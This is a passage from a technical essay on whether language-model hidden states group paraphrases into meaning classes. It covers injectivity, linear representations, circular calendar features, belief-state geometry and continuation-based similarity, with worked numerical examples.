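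In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and added to each the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, so the largest-score rule puts all these texts in one class. Yet the closest two final hidden states were 3.5 apart in Mistral 7B and 6.2 apart in Llama 3.1 8B. Injectivity is therefore compatible with large classes, although this class contains texts on unrelated subjects and isn't a meaning in any ordinary sense.

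The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random parameters. Injectivity is therefore a consequence of the architecture, and it doesn't count against the idea that training leads a model to represent what paraphrases have in common. Testing that idea requires looking for something other than identical vectors.

### Why "nearly equal" does not define classes

Treating texts with nearly equal vectors as having the same meaning doesn't produce equivalence classes, because closeness isn't transitive. Suppose three texts have the vectors 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line, and two texts share a meaning if their vectors are at most 1 apart. The first and second texts then share a meaning, and so do the second and third, but the first and third don't, because their vectors are 1.6 apart.

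A smaller tolerance doesn't help. With a tolerance of 0.001, the same problem arises for 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016. Only a tolerance of zero works for every possible set of vectors, and that takes us back to exact classes with one member each.

Closeness can still happen to be transitive on a particular set of texts. With a tolerance of 1, the vectors 0, 0.3, 5 and 5.2 fall into two clear groups. Researchers can measure whether paraphrases form such groups inside a model. But there are plenty of intermediate sentences that could fill the gaps between groups. We can change "The bridge closed at noon" to "a minute past noon", then "two minutes past noon", and so on until evening. If each step moves the vector only slightly, each sentence will be close to the next, but the first won't be close to the last.

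A clustering rule can group close points into classes, but the classes depend on the rule. One rule puts two points in the same class whenever a chain of close points connects them. This puts 0, 0.8 and 1.6 together, and it could also put noon and evening together. Another rule divides the line into boxes of length 1. If the boxes start at whole numbers, 0 and 0.8 share a box and 1.6 is in the next one. If we shift the boxes by a half, all three points are in different boxes. We can't tell from the distances which of these groupings is right.

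We can also define classes through a readout, which is any function that takes a hidden state and returns an answer. A readout might be a trained classifier or the model's own later layers. It sorts texts into equivalence classes by the answer it gives, so the choice of readout determines which differences between texts matter. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) defines equivalence in this way for strings of symbols. One of its functions counts the zeros and ones in a string, so 01 and 10 are equivalent. The counts show whether a string has as many zeros as ones, but not whether a zero comes before a one.

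### Information contained and information used

A hidden state contains a piece of information if some function could recover it from the state. A later computation uses that information if changing it can change the result. Injectivity concerns only what the state contains. In exact arithmetic, the last hidden state almost surely contains the whole text, including every choice of wording, and Nikolaou and colleagues have recovered exact texts from the hidden states of real models.

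They conclude that if a researcher fails to find something about the text in a hidden state, this isn't because the information is missing. That is right, but the information may be very hard to use. A single number can contain a whole book if we write each letter as two decimal digits, so that "hello" becomes 0.0805121215. The map from books to numbers is injective, but we can't find out what a book is about by doing a simple calculation on its number.

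Information in a hidden state can also be easy to find without affecting a particular answer. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0.002) after "The bridge closed at noon." and (3, 0.007) after "The bridge shut at noon.", where the first coordinate records what happened and the second records the choice of verb. A later layer that computes whether cars could cross at one o'clock might use only the first coordinate, in which case the two vectors would be equivalent for that task. A layer that helps to repeat the sentence word for word would also need the second coordinate, which differs between them.

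*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models have states of this kind, which group inputs by what a later computation needs. It starts from the Nerode classes of automata theory. A machine that tracks only whether a string contains an odd number of ones is in the same state after reading 10110 as after reading 1. The paper suggests that in language models, comparable states may be spread across many coordinates and vary with the context and the task. Unlike the machine's state, however, a transformer's hidden state still distinguishes the two strings. Researchers therefore have to study what a model's later layers do with the vectors, or what it finally writes, to find out which texts it treats as equivalent.

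## Linear subspace, linear quotient or curved surface

Soatto and colleagues contrast their quotient with a linear subspace because many researchers expect linear structure inside language models. Their expectation, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its vector space. The hypothesis and the quotient account mostly concern different things, and both can be true.

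### Concepts as directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines the hypothesis exactly. A concept here is anything about a text that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. Each concept has pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender.

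The definitions rely on the last step of a model's computation. The model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary and computes the token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. A concept has a linear representation if, for every pair of tokens that differ only in that concept, the difference between their vectors points in the same direction. For example, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" should be a positive multiple of the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man".

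The log odds of "queen" against "king" are the difference between their logits, which is the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between their vectors. If that difference is a multiple of a direction shared by all pairs that differ in the same concept, a single dot product with the shared direction shows which word of any such pair the model favors. Park and colleagues also define a matching direction for hidden states. They prove that moving a hidden state along it changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "King" against "king". When they moved Llama 2 7B's hidden state in this direction after the words "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

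They tested 27 concepts in the same model, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

Comparing two concepts requires measuring the angle between their vectors, which depends on the choice of inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The dot product is the usual choice, but the training objective doesn't favor it. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every hidden state. Every logit stays the same, but the perpendicular token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart.

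Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by its effect on concepts. Language and gender can vary separately, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", so their directions should be perpendicular. Suppose also that the gender of a random word in the vocabulary is statistically independent of its language. They derive a family of suitable inner products from assumptions like this and use the simplest, uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Dividing by the covariance corrects for directions in which the token vectors are more spread out. If the stretched first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, the inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the two are perpendicular again.

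None of these concepts is the meaning of a whole sentence. "The bridge closed" and "The choir sang" are both in English and in the past tense, but they describe different events. Some of the 27 concepts are differences that a quotient by meaning should remove. One separates common words from rarer synonyms, and four separate words from their translations. The definition by pairs also leaves out some things that researchers look for inside models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite to pair it with.

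Attributes could still jointly determine a meaning. Suppose that a fixed list of linear readouts captured every respect in which sentences can differ in meaning. Two hidden states would then have the same meaning exactly when every readout gave zero for their difference. The vectors for which every readout gives zero form a linear subspace, so the meanings would form a linear quotient of the hidden-state space.

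### When the subspace and the quotient agree

Suppose that hidden states have three coordinates, where the first two represent a sentence's meaning and the third represents its wording. "The bridge closed at noon" might be at (2, 5, 1) and "The bridge shut at noon" at (2, 5, 4). The third axis, N, is then a nuisance direction, which means that hidden states move along it when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The elements of the quotient by N are the lines parallel to N, and both sentences are on the line whose first two coordinates are (2, 5).

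Each line crosses the floor, the plane where the third coordinate is 0, at exactly one point. We can match the line with that point, as we did with the vertical lines in the two-dimensional example. The quotient therefore has the same structure as the floor.

The floor is a complement of N, which means that every vector is the sum of one vector in the floor and one in N, in exactly one way. The tilted plane where the third coordinate equals the first is another complement. It also crosses each line once, but it represents our two sentences by (2, 5, 2) instead of (2, 5, 0). To describe meanings as a subspace, we have to choose one of these planes, whereas the quotient requires no such choice. This is the only real difference between the two descriptions when all changes of wording lie in one subspace N and no change of meaning does. The finitely many sentences occupy only some of the points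 in either the plane or the quotient.

The conditions are demanding because N must be the same for every sentence. If rewording moved sentences about bridges along the first axis and sentences about choirs along the second, N would have to contain both axes, and the quotient would lose all the information about meaning in the first two coordinates. Only measurements of paraphrases can show how close real models come to having a single N.

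In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of split for single attributes. They divided the space of hidden states into a concept subspace and its perpendicular complement. Ideally, the concept subspace contains only information about the concept, and the complement contains none of it. A one-dimensional subspace held much of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural, and changing the hidden state within that subspace let them control the verb's form in two models. The same approach didn't let them control grammatical gender in French.

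They also point out that if a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, we can infer the number from the choice of verb even after removing the correct number direction. Wording and meaning are correlated too, since texts about law tend to use legal vocabulary. Information about wording could therefore remain in the other coordinates even if we found the right N.

### An exact case in every model

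Grouping logit vectors by the probabilities they produce gives an exact linear quotient in every language model. Here N is the line of multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. One complement of N contains the vectors whose logits sum to zero, and another contains those whose last logit is zero. The logits (5, 4, 3) correspond to (1, 0, −1) in the first complement and (2, 1, 0) in the second.

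Taking log-probabilities also gives one vector from each class, in this case (−0.41, −1.41, −2.41), but these vectors don't form a subspace. The exponentials of each vector's entries are probabilities, so they must add up to 1. If we double the example vector, they add up to only about 0.51. The possible vectors of log-probabilities form a curved surface that crosses each line of the quotient exactly once.

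So the same linear quotient can appear as a flat plane or a curved surface, depending on which vector is chosen to represent each class. Finding that a model's vectors lie on a curved surface doesn't show that the quotient is nonlinear.

### Circles, curves and sheets

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. By changing hidden states, they also found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as calculating which day is two days after Monday.

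A single direction can't represent the days of the week well, because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The circle still lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues accept that the feature is linear in that sense.

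Whether the quotient is linear depends on whether texts about the same day can lie at different distances from the circle's center. If texts about Monday differ only outside the circle's plane, a linear map onto the plane sends them all to one point. The quotient is then the plane, which is linear, although the days occupy only a circle in it. If texts about Monday instead lie in the same direction from the center but at various distances, each day's class is a ray. The quotient is then the circle of directions, which isn't linear.

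Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give some evidence about how a model's later layers treat this plane. They drew a closed curve through the average hidden states for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 2, they moved a weekday's hidden state along the curve in equal steps, and they recorded the effect at layer 28 and on the output. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The regions of slow change also extended inward and outward from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

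The later layers therefore seem to treat the plane more like seven sectors than a continuous circle. A division into seven sectors is a finite quotient, like the division into two half-planes. The quotient is only approximate here, because sensitivity within the sectors is low but not zero. It also depends on the layer, since moving the hidden state at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly.

Engels and colleagues thought the circle might also represent continuous time, because phrases such as "early" and "late" shifted a day toward its neighbors. Gupta and colleagues tested this with clock times, which shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but moving it in a direction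 outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekdays formed seven clusters with few points between them.

These shapes can arise from simple word statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove their results for word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and learn one vector per word from such counts. Training fits the vectors so that the dot product of any two roughly matches how strongly their words are associated.

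The four seasons show why this produces a circle. Suppose that a season's association is 2 with itself, 1 with each of its neighbors and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. We need four vectors with these dot products, and (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) work. They lie in order around a circle, although nobody programmed the cycle of seasons into the model.

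With twelve months, the same symmetry gives coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year, and the largest pair traces a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, with ripples from the higher frequencies. Places form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. When they removed the counts of months appearing together, the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season and carried enough information to put the months in order.

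A curved arrangement can still allow a linear readout. The points (t, t²) lie on a parabola, but the first coordinate gives t exactly. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover positions in time or space from curved arrangements, and that the error shrinks as the readout uses more coordinates.

Straight directions have a similar explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near other words by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own fixed vector. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" then exactly equals the vector for "queen".

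A model can have straight directions for some attributes, a closed loop for the months and a curved sheet for places, all in the same vector space. This rules out the simplest linear picture, in which every concept is a single direction. These results don't settle whether sentence meanings form a linear quotient, because they concern single words and attributes. Finding a circle also doesn't show that the model uses it, since Gupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle and still compute its answer some other way.

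### What equivalent models must share

Two models can give every token the same probability after every text and still have different hidden states, as the doubling and halving of coordinates showed. Their predictions don't determine any property that differs between such models. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) works out which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share.

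Suppose two models have hidden states of the same size and make identical predictions. Suppose also that in one of them the hidden states span the whole space, and so do the differences between token vectors. Then an invertible linear map turns the final hidden states of one model into those of the other. This map can turn a circle into an ellipse but not into a straight line. It keeps parallel lines parallel and turns a linear quotient into another linear quotient, but it can change angles and distances.

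If the token vectors don't span the whole space, part of the hidden state has no effect on the next-token probabilities. Suppose every token vector is zero in its third coordinate. One model's hidden state could be (2, 5, 1) and another's (2, 5, 1000) without changing any logit. Marconato and colleagues prove that the parts that affect the predictions must match up to an invertible linear map, while the rest can differ arbitrarily. We can therefore compare the models only after taking a linear quotient that removes the irrelevant part. However, this quotient groups hidden states by their next-token probabilities, which may be unrelated to paraphrase. In real models it may also remove nothing, since there are usually far more tokens than coordinates.

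The title *All or None* refers to a result about questions. If the question "Is the text written in English?" is added to a text, the part of the hidden state that decides between "yes" and "no" after the question might, in some models, be a linear function, plus a constant, of the hidden state before it. A linear readout could then predict the model's answer before the question is asked. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions, provided that it involves only the parts of the vectors that affect those predictions. Their result would apply equally to a question about what a sentence means. Whether such a linear readout exists at the final layer would then depend only on the model's predictions.

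However, no two separately trained models have exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without any linear map relating their hidden states.

We can see how with four tokens, "was", "were", "is" and "are". In each model below, a context that calls for one of these words has the hidden state shown, and the word's token vector is five times that hidden state.

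| Next word | Hidden state in model 1 | Hidden state in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| was | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| were | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| is | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| are | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both models give the right word a probability of about 99.99 percent. In model 1, the first coordinate is positive for the past tense and negative for the present, so tense has a direction. In model 2, the past-tense words are at opposite corners of a square and the present-tense words are at the other two. No straight line separates the two tenses, so a linear readout for tense would work in model 1 and fail in model 2.

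The models do differ in how they divide the remaining 0.01 percent. When the right word is "was", the probability of "were" is about 1 in 22,000 in model 1 and about 1 in 500 million in model 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives such unlikely words almost no weight. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the token vectors grew longer, while a measure of how much the hidden states differed stayed above 0.999 out of 1.

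Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives more weight to unlikely words. They prove that two models close enough by this distance must have similar hidden states. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar hidden states, so large models may be less prone to the problem than the worst case suggests. But when the researchers trained the same image classifier twice, trucks lay between cars and ships in one version and between cars and horses in the other, although both did about equally well on test images.

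Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone who calls a representation linear must say which changes to the vectors only redescribe it. If every invertible linear map only redescribes it, then the dimensions of subspaces and whether differences between vectors are parallel are real properties of the representation, but angles and distances are not. If only rotations and shifts do, angles and distances are real properties too. Two researchers who agree on every measurement of a model can therefore still disagree about its geometry, because they may differ on which changes only redescribe it.

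Asking whether meanings form a linear quotient is better than asking whether paraphrases point in similar directions, because the answer doesn't depend on angles. But the answer can still differ between models that predict almost the same text. The theorems of Marconato, Nielsen and their colleagues apply only to the final hidden state. No comparable results are known for the middle layers, where two models with identical predictions could have quite different geometries.

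## Small models trained where the correct classes are known

Nobody can list the correct equivalence classes of English sentences, so it is hard to tell whether a model has grouped two sentences correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial data. They write a rule that generates strings and work out from it which beginnings of strings have the same possible continuations. They then train a small model on the strings without giving it the rule or the classes, so any grouping it develops must come from learning to predict the next token.

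### The Myhill–Nerode relation

Two beginnings of a string are equivalent under the Myhill–Nerode relation, and so belong to the same Nerode class, if exactly the same endings complete them into valid strings. For example, if the valid strings are those made of a's and b's with an even number of a's, then beginnings with an even number of a's form one class and beginnings with an odd number form the other.

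These classes can serve as the states of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and stores only its current state. Reading a b leaves the machine in the same state, and reading an a moves it to the other one. The current state is enough because adding the same letter to two equivalent beginnings always gives two equivalent beginnings. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, such an automaton can recognize the valid strings exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one that does has one state per class. For example, no finite automaton can check that a string has as many a's as b's, because "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on each need a different number of b's and so belong to different classes.

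The version for probabilities groups two beginnings together if each continuation has the same probability after both. These groups are the same-continuation classes. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls them causal states. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes them as minimal sufficient statistics for prediction, meaning that knowing the class is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole beginning, and any coarser grouping loses some predictive information.

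### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues computed such classes for several simple sources and looked for them inside small transformers. As an illustration, they use a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the source's place in the cycle. The best inference is a list of three probabilities, one for each step, which are updated by Bayes' rule after each new digit. This list is called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that a model believes anything.

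After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50 percent chance of being 0 in both cases. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 for the beginning "01" and 1 for the beginning "10". Grouping beginnings by the next digit alone would put these two together, but they belong to different same-continuation classes.

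The main experiment used Mess3, a source with three internal states that emits three letters. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's final hidden states, which had 64 coordinates, to the correct belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the strings, the best map sent every hidden state to the center of the triangle, so the original fit didn't come merely from having 64 coordinates.

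A map like this sends hidden states with the same belief state to roughly the same point, so it gives an approximate linear quotient. The hidden states can still differ, as injectivity requires. But Mess3 can't show whether the transformer represents more than the next-letter probabilities, because those probabilities already determine the belief state.

A second source distinguishes the two possibilities. It emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit of each triple doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these belief states. Differences in next-digit probabilities explained only 31 percent of the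 variation in these distances, while differences between the belief states explained 95 percent. The transformer therefore represented strings differently even when they gave the same probabilities for the next digit and differed only in the probabilities for later ones.

However, the linear map worked well only on the hidden states from all the layers joined into one long vector, not on those from any single layer. The final layer needs only the next digit's probabilities, so it doesn't have to keep the other differences between belief states in an easily readable form. A transformer can also solve the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that someone built by hand. They didn't test whether the trained transformers use the belief states to make predictions.

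*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers, sometimes in far fewer dimensions than a conventional description of the source would need. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes some departures from the ideal geometry to attention, which combines information from earlier positions in parallel instead of updating the probabilities one token at a time.

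Models can also learn classes that are too coarse. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a stream of tokens that combined five independent sources. The trained transformer used about 11 dimensions, close to the 5 × 2 = 10 needed to track each source separately and far fewer than the 3⁵ − 1 = 242 needed to represent every combination of their states.

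The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the correct beliefs about the five sources depend on one another, so tracking each source separately loses information. Suppose two coins have landed either both heads or both tails, with equal probability. Each coin considered separately has a 50 percent chance of heads, as it would if the two were unrelated, so separate tracking can't distinguish these situations. The transformers still began with about 10 dimensions at every noise level. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information.

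### Testing which sequences a model treats alike

A model may not treat two sequences with the same state alike, even if a researcher can read that state from its hidden states with a good linear fit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this by comparing the continuations that a model allows after each sequence.

They first show why checking the next token isn't enough, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

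The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. It counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 percent. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at continuations allowed after only one. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that the model makes.

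Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The correct state is the current intersection and the destination. The table shows the results for three kinds of training routes.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
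|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on random routes separates almost all the routes it should, but half the time it also separates routes that belong together, so its classes are too fine. The other two models make this mistake and also fail to separate routes that belong in different classes. In all three models, a linear probe can usually find the current intersection, so the probe would put two routes to the same intersection in one class even when the model's predictions for them differ.

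The compression test is strict because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing a disagreement, the model would pass only about 21 percent of the time. The classes could therefore be nearly right, though not exact, even when the score is low.

Two further results suggest that the problem is more serious than occasional mistakes. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-route model's routes, and it contained many impossible streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1 percent of turns reduced the shortest-route model's success rate from 99 to 69 percent, but the random-route model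 still succeeded 97 percent of the time when half of the turns were replaced.

Training data made an even larger difference in the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A model trained on championship games scored 0 percent on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 98 percent on compression and at least 99 percent on both distinction measures. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce almost exactly the right classes. The championship model probably scored lower because expert games cover only a narrow selection of the legal continuations, so predicting their moves depends less on learning which move orders lead to the same board.

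The researchers also tested large language models from 2024 on logic puzzles in English. Each puzzle describes where three people are sitting, and two sets of statements lead to the same state if they leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the full arrangement, but it passed the compression test 21 percent of the time. Qwen 1.5 110B scored highest of the eight models on this test, at 53 percent.

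### Grouping by what can come next

A model might also group sequences one way when predicting tokens and another way when learning a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the second grouping in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each correct state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 100 labeled examples, and recorded its labels for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. A model that groups sequences by state should always give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same state, and often give them different labels if they lead to different states.

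In one of their tasks, a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay put. The walker can't step left from position 1 or right from position 5, but all three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4. Grouping positions by their legal next moves gives three classes instead of five. Longer continuations separate the middle positions. For example, two steps to the left are legal from position 3 but not from position 2.

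Vafa and colleagues scored how well the models separated different states, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. The table shows the transformer's scores.

| Task | States with the same legal next moves | States with different legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Othello | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The same gap appeared in all five types of network they tested. The models therefore lean toward grouping states by their legal next moves, but they don't group by these alone, or the scores in the middle column would be close to 0. The researchers also fine-tuned models to output the whole Othello board. These models often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

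Pre-training still helped, despite this coarser grouping. A pre-trained transformer learned to tell which player had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random parameters. The coarser grouping is also compatible with the nearly perfect Othello result from 2024, because the two tests used different models and defined classes differently. The earlier test defined them by the continuations that a model allows, while this one defined them by how fine-tuning carries over from one sequence to another.

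In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) offer a theory that predicts a similar tendency, based on which tokens ever follow a context in the training data. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat", "dog" and "fish". After one context, "cat" and "dog" are equally common, and after another, "cat" is nine times as common as "dog". "Fish" never follows either context.

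A model can match the frequencies of "cat" and "dog" with a fixed difference between their logits, which is 0 for the first context and about 2.2 for the second. But no finite logit gives "fish" a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing its logit down relative to the others. The logits might look like this at two stages of training:

| Stage | First context | Second context | Angle between them |
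|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | (1, 1, −2) | (2.1, −0.1, −2) | 32° |
| Later | (10, 10, −20) | (11.1, 8.9, −20) | 4° |

The two vectors increasingly point in the same direction because the same words can follow both contexts, but the vectors never merge. Their difference is (1.1, −1.1, 0) at both stages, which preserves the different frequencies. Zhao and colleagues show that the hidden states of such contexts also converge in direction. They call this subspace collapse, but it is compatible with injectivity.

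Their proof treats each context's hidden state as a vector that training can adjust freely. It also requires that hidden states have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training reduces the error to its theoretical minimum. Large language models usually have far more tokens than coordinates, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that leading models don't reach the minimum.

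They tested the prediction on small transformers trained on simple children's stories. In one with a 104-word vocabulary, contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar hidden states. These contexts allow similar next words, but they aren't paraphrases because they describe different children.

The theory is even less like a theory of meaning when contexts are long, because most long contexts occur only once in a body of text and so are followed by only one token. Taken literally, the theory then predicts that all contexts followed by "the" draw together, whatever they are about. A follow-up, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), looks at broader patterns in which words follow which contexts. It finds that the main directions of variation in these patterns correspond to linguistic concepts, which gives contexts degrees of similarity instead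 of sorting them into classes.

### From artificial strings to ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the belief-state experiment closer to real language. A small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote text while Jerpelea added one of eight vectors, arranged in a ring, to its hidden states. At each token, the vector had a 95 percent chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to a neighbor on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text and fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the best possible beliefs about which vector was active.

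The map explained 49 percent of the variation in these beliefs, but it also explained 41 percent in a control model, whose training text came from a process that could jump to any of the other seven vectors instead of only to a neighbor. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing the vector's effect on the text, and only a little from learning the order of the ring. The two models differed more clearly in their average hidden states for the eight vectors. In the first model, these had a circular component that matched the correct order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The control model's average hidden states did not favor the correct order.

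Even a perfect fit here would not have recovered the classes of passages that share the same continuations. Two passages can support the same belief about the active vector and still continue quite differently if one is about a video game and the other about a storm. There is even less evidence from text without a planted variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states using a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler features, and found only one group of features supported by both prediction and intervention.

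Artificial languages also leave out some of what makes sentence meaning difficult. In the language of strings with an even number of a's, the rule determines whether two beginnings are equivalent, whereas annotators disagree about whether some English sentences are paraphrases. A model of this language can also forget where the a's were, because the valid endings depend only on whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. In English, a later sentence can refer back to the exact words of an earlier one.

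## Grouping texts by how the model continues or answers

Researchers can derive the same-continuation classes of an artificial language from its rule. For English and a real language model, they can't compare every continuation of two input texts, but they can compare a sample. They can also ask the model one question many times and group its answers, which compares outputs rather than inputs.

### Comparing texts by sampled continuations

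Liu and colleagues represent a text s by the scores of its continuations. For a continuation t of m tokens, the score is the geometric mean:

M(t | s) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the probability that the model gives to one token of t after s and the earlier tokens of t. To compare two texts u and v, they sample 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and compute M(t | u) and M(t | v) for every continuation t. The distance between u and v is the average of |ln M(t | u) − ln M(t | v)| over these 40 continuations. They found that 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens give most of the benefit of larger samples.

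Suppose we sample one continuation of each text. After "The bridge closed at noon." the model writes "Traffic backed up for miles", which scores 0.20 after that sentence and 0.16 after "The bridge shut at midday." After the second sentence it writes "It reopened at dusk", which scores 0.12 after either sentence. The log scores differ by 0.22 for the first continuation and 0 for the second, so the distance, which is the average, is 0.11. If we replace the second sentence with "The choir sang at noon.", the traffic continuation might score 0.20 after the bridge sentence and 0.02 after the choir sentence, while "The audience applauded" might score 0.03 and 0.30. The log scores then differ by 2.30 for both continuations, so the distance is 2.30.

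Liu and colleagues tested this on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for models that are now several generations old.

| Method | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the next token only | Falcon 7B | 22.4 |
| Probability of one sentence after the other | Falcon 7B | 47.5 |
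| Sampled continuations | GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Sampled continuations | Falcon 7B | 65.7 |
| Sampled continuations | LLaMA 33B | 66.6 |
| Vectors trained to reflect similarity (SimCSE) | BERT | 76.3 |

Comparing continuations longer than one token nearly tripled Falcon's rank correlation. But a rank correlation measures whether more similar pairs get smaller distances, not whether sentences fall into separate groups.

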